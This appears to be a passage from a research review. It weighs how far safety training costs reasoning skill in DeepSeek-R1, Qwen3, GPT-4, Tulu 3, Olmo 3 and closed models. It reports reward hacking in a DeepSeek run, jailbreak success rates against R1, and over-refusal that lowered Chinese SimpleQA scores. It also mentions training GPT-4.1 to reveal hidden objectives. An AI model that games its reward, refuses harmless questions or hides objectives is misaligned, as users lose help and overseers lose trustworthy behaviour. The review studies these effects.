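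DeepSeek kept the general part short because it found that more training on the helpfulness reward could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to write answers that the scoring model overrates. In its example run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. This is direct evidence that RL towards a general goal can damage reasoning when it goes on too long. However, that run used a helpfulness reward, and a safety reward might have different flaws.

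DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on its distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Performance stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in programming. DeepSeek accepted the drop because the reasoning became easier to read.

DeepSeek's safety tables cover the finished model and not Dev3, so it is unclear how much safety the last stage added. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 harmful or sensitive questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its service. When DeepSeek wrapped the questions in jailbreak templates, the rate was 85.9%. The corresponding rates for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but doesn't reason at length, were 17.6% and 36.4%. R1's safety training evidently could have gone much further, and a developer who wanted a much safer model might have had to accept a greater loss of reasoning skill.

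#### The fall on Chinese SimpleQA

One score in the table, accuracy on Chinese SimpleQA, fell in the last stage, from 66.9% to 63.7%. The benchmark has 3,000 questions, so the drop is about 2.6 standard errors and probably not due to chance. DeepSeek attributed R1's weak result on this test to refusals the model learned in safety RL.

A small increase in refusals could account for the whole drop from 66.9% to 63.7%. If the model is right on 70% of the questions it attempts, the first score means that it attempts 95.6% of all the questions and the second means that it attempts 91.0%, a difference of fewer than one question in twenty.

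The other scores fit this explanation. Accuracy on the English version of the test rose by 5.2 points in the same stage, and accuracy on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose by 5.4. If the model had forgotten facts in general or become worse at Chinese, at least one of these scores would probably have fallen too.

A refusal is still unhelpful to someone with an innocent question, but it isn't a loss of reasoning. SimpleQA questions require almost no reasoning because each answer is a single short fact, such as a date or a name. The drop therefore counts towards the alignment tax but not the safety tax.

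#### What the averages can't show

A model can also get worse on particular problems while its overall score rises slightly, as Shen and colleagues found within single RL runs. R1 scored 1.7 points higher on AIME, but it could have learned to solve several problems while solving others less often than before.

DeepSeek reports that R1 solves 90.0% of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts. The same figure for Dev3 would help show whether the last stage narrowed the range of problems the model can solve, but DeepSeek's stage-by-stage table gives only average accuracy for AIME.

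### Qwen3

Alibaba's results for Qwen3 come closer to the order of training at issue, because they include SFT on a model that had just been through RL. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest models go through four stages after pretraining:

1. SFT on a small set of long reasoning examples.
2. RL on mathematics, programming and similar problems with checkable answers.
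3. SFT that teaches the model to answer either with or without a chain of thought, depending on a flag in the prompt.
4. RL on more than 20 general tasks.

Alibaba tested the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. The scores below are for answers with a chain of thought. In the Arena-Hard test, a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After SFT for two modes | After general RL |
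|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

Over the two later stages, the AIME score fell by 2.4 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 2.7, while the GPQA score barely changed. Alibaba averaged 64 answers to each AIME problem, so the standard error of the AIME drop due to random variation in the answers is at most 1.2 points. The decline on these 30 problems is therefore probably real, but 30 problems are too few to estimate how large it would be on others.

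Alibaba suggests that training on a broader range of tasks may have weakened the model's specialized skills, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. The model gained much more than it lost, improving by 12 points on IFEval and 7 on Arena-Hard.

This is the clearest case of a developer reporting that later training lowered reasoning scores, but it doesn't measure how safety training affects reasoning. The SFT stage covered subjects such as translation, creative writing and role-playing. The general RL stage aimed at following instructions and formats, pleasing users, using tools and handling specialized tasks. Alibaba doesn't list safety among the aims of either stage. The training data may have included some safety examples, but nobody outside the company could separate their effect from that of everything else.

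The larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, doesn't show the same decline. Its AIME score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps of reasoning RL, and the finished model scored 85.7%. The first two scores come from monitoring during training, which may have used different settings from the final evaluation, so this is only rough evidence that the loss was smaller in the larger model.

#### Why the SFT did so little damage

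In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, SFT after RL erased 12.0 of the 15.4 points that RL had added. Qwen3-32B lost only 1.9 points on AIME in the corresponding stage. The most obvious difference is the source of the reasoning examples. Fu and colleagues used solutions by other models. Alibaba combined replay with self-generated data. To keep performance from dropping, it had the RL-trained model solve problems from the first stage again and included the good solutions in the SFT data. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show how much the examples helped.

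The rest of Alibaba's SFT data includes examples of answers without reasoning. These have an empty chain of thought, as do the "None" refusals that lowered the score of one of Zhang, Loye and colleagues' models by 19 points. Yet Qwen3-32B still reasoned at length when it was supposed to. It probably helped that a flag marked the examples in which the model should skip its reasoning, and that the data also included many examples with reasoning. One-line refusals usually come with neither the flag nor the reasoning examples, so a model trained on them has to infer from the content of a request whether to reason.

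The two modes also show how much a model's score can depend on whether it uses a chain of thought. After the SFT stage, Qwen3-32B scored 81.9% on AIME with one and 28.5% without. Both scores came from the same weights, so the 53-point gap can't be due to lost knowledge or damaged skills. If refusal training made a model skip its chain of thought on mathematics problems, its score could fall just as far even though the skill remained intact.

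Alibaba later released some Qwen3 models that always think. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* notes that one of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, has no switch between modes. Such a model doesn't need a training stage that teaches switching, though the small losses in the 32-billion-parameter model may have played no part in Alibaba's decision to make this change.

### Claims of little or no tax

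The best-known developer claim comes from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which predates reasoning models. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams to the pretrained GPT-4 and to the version it had trained by RL on human preferences. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the later version 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that this training hadn't substantially changed the model's capability.

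The nearly equal averages hide sizeable changes in both directions:

| Exam | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7 | 63.3 | +11.6 |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +10.0 |
| LSAT | 67.0 | 72.0 | +5.0 |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4 | 86.2 | −5.2 |
| AP Art History | 72.5 | 66.2 | −6.3 |
| SAT, writing | 90.9 | 84.1 | −6.8 |

Most of these changes could be due to chance. The GRE percentages fit a 40-question test, on which a ten-point gain would mean four more correct answers. Scores on the two mathematics exams moved in opposite directions, so they don't suggest a general effect on mathematical ability.

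OpenAI compared GPT-4's exam performance before and after alignment training. It left out the free-response questions, which would have required more extended reasoning, because the aligned model's better grasp of instructions would have given it an unfair advantage. More importantly, the model had only been pretrained before alignment, with no RL on reasoning problems. The comparison is good evidence that alignment training didn't damage what GPT-4 had learned in pretraining, but it can't show whether such training erodes reasoning skills learned through RL.

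#### Tulu 3

The Allen Institute for AI tested the effect of safety data more directly in *Tulu 3* (2024). Its researchers trained open models with SFT on a mixture that included safety examples, then with DPO, and finally with RL with verifiable rewards. When they left the safety examples out of the SFT mixture, the models' other skills changed little.

This kind of test is better than a comparison between stages because only the safety data changes. If the safety examples had hurt math performance, the model trained without them should have done better at math. But Tulu 3 doesn't reason at length, and its safety examples came before RL and were mixed with many others. The result therefore supports mixing safety data in early, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer adds the same data at the end.

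For the largest Tulu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, the researchers also give average scores after each stage:

| | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without safety tests | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Average of six safety tests | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

The model's safety score was highest after SFT. Two later stages raised its other scores by 3.7 points and lowered its safety score by only 1.0, so a final round of safety tuning would have had little to fix.

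#### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which STAR-1 later followed, is more relevant to reasoning models. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had no safety alignment. It gave the model written safety rules with each request and collected the resulting chains of thought. It then used SFT and RL to train the model to reason the same way without seeing the rules.

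OpenAI reported that the method made its models both harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. This is a strong claim about the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but it concerns which requests a model answers, so we can't infer from it whether the models solved as many hard mathematics problems afterwards.

Two features of this method give reason to expect only a small loss of reasoning ability. The safety examples contain real reasoning, and the model being trained wrote them. In experiments on distilled models, the first feature was associated with much smaller losses, and the second may also help. Comparing scores on AIME or a similar test from just before and just after the safety training would show whether the loss is in fact small.

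### Changes in the order of training

In the experiments on distilled models, safety training is a separate, final stage. Several developers have moved away from that order, which changes what can be measured.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in 2025, DeepSeek merged RL for reasoning and RL for alignment into a single stage. DeepSeek said this was to avoid the forgetting that can occur when a model trains on one kind of task after another. It had added general requests to R1's RL training only in the last 400 steps. Merged training can reward both correct solutions and acceptable behaviour throughout the run, so an update that improves one but worsens the other is more likely to be corrected.

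Nvidia took nearly the opposite approach with Nemotron-Cascade, also from 2025. It ran separate RL stages in sequence, starting with human preferences, then instruction following, mathematics and programming. Nvidia reported that later stages rarely lowered the scores from earlier ones, which fits the finding that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. But because alignment came first, the results are better evidence on whether reasoning training erodes alignment than on whether alignment training erodes reasoning.

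The Allen Institute mixed safety examples into the SFT data for Olmo 3, as it did for Tulu 3, and finished training with RL. Because the institute released a checkpoint from each stage, outsiders can see at which stage a model became safe. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter models on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, two sets of harmful requests. "Think" is the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length.

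| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Nearly all of the safety improvement had happened by the end of SFT. The next stage, DPO, made the model somewhat less safe. RL then recovered the loss on SORRY-Bench but not fully on AILuminate.

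These results agree with the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which safety learned early mostly survived later SFT and RL.

Mixing or merging makes any loss of reasoning skill harder to measure. When safety examples are spread through a whole training stage, no checkpoint from before safety tuning has the full reasoning skill. The only way to measure the loss is to train a second model without the safety data, as the Tulu 3 researchers did. This is practical for SFT on a small model but very expensive for large-scale RL. A merged run could therefore lose several points of reasoning accuracy without a visible drop, because the score would still rise, but more slowly than it would have without the safety data.

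### Closed models

For a commercial model whose weights are secret, the main public source is usually its system card, the developer's description of the model's abilities and risks. System cards typically give benchmark scores for the finished model, but these scores alone don't show whether safety training lowered them. A model that scores 90% on a mathematics test may have scored 90% or 94% before safety training.

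Unless a developer also publishes the score from the checkpoint before safety training, outsiders can't tell whether its safety methods avoid reducing reasoning ability or whether the gains from reasoning RL are just large enough to offset the loss. Comparing successive models from the same company doesn't help, because each new model is usually also trained with more computing power and different data. Outsiders can't measure the earlier score themselves because they don't have access to that checkpoint.

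Researchers can fine-tune some commercial models further and compare the results. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit to hidden objectives when asked about them. They tested the model before and after on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects, and found no significant change on any of them.

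This is encouraging for one kind of safety training, but GPT-4.1 doesn't write a long chain of thought before it answers, and learning to report an objective is quite different from learning to refuse. A test of 30 problems can also miss a loss of several points. The study is more useful for showing that the comparison takes little extra work. A developer that already runs these benchmarks on its finished reasoning model would only have to run them again on the checkpoint from just before safety training and publish both scores.
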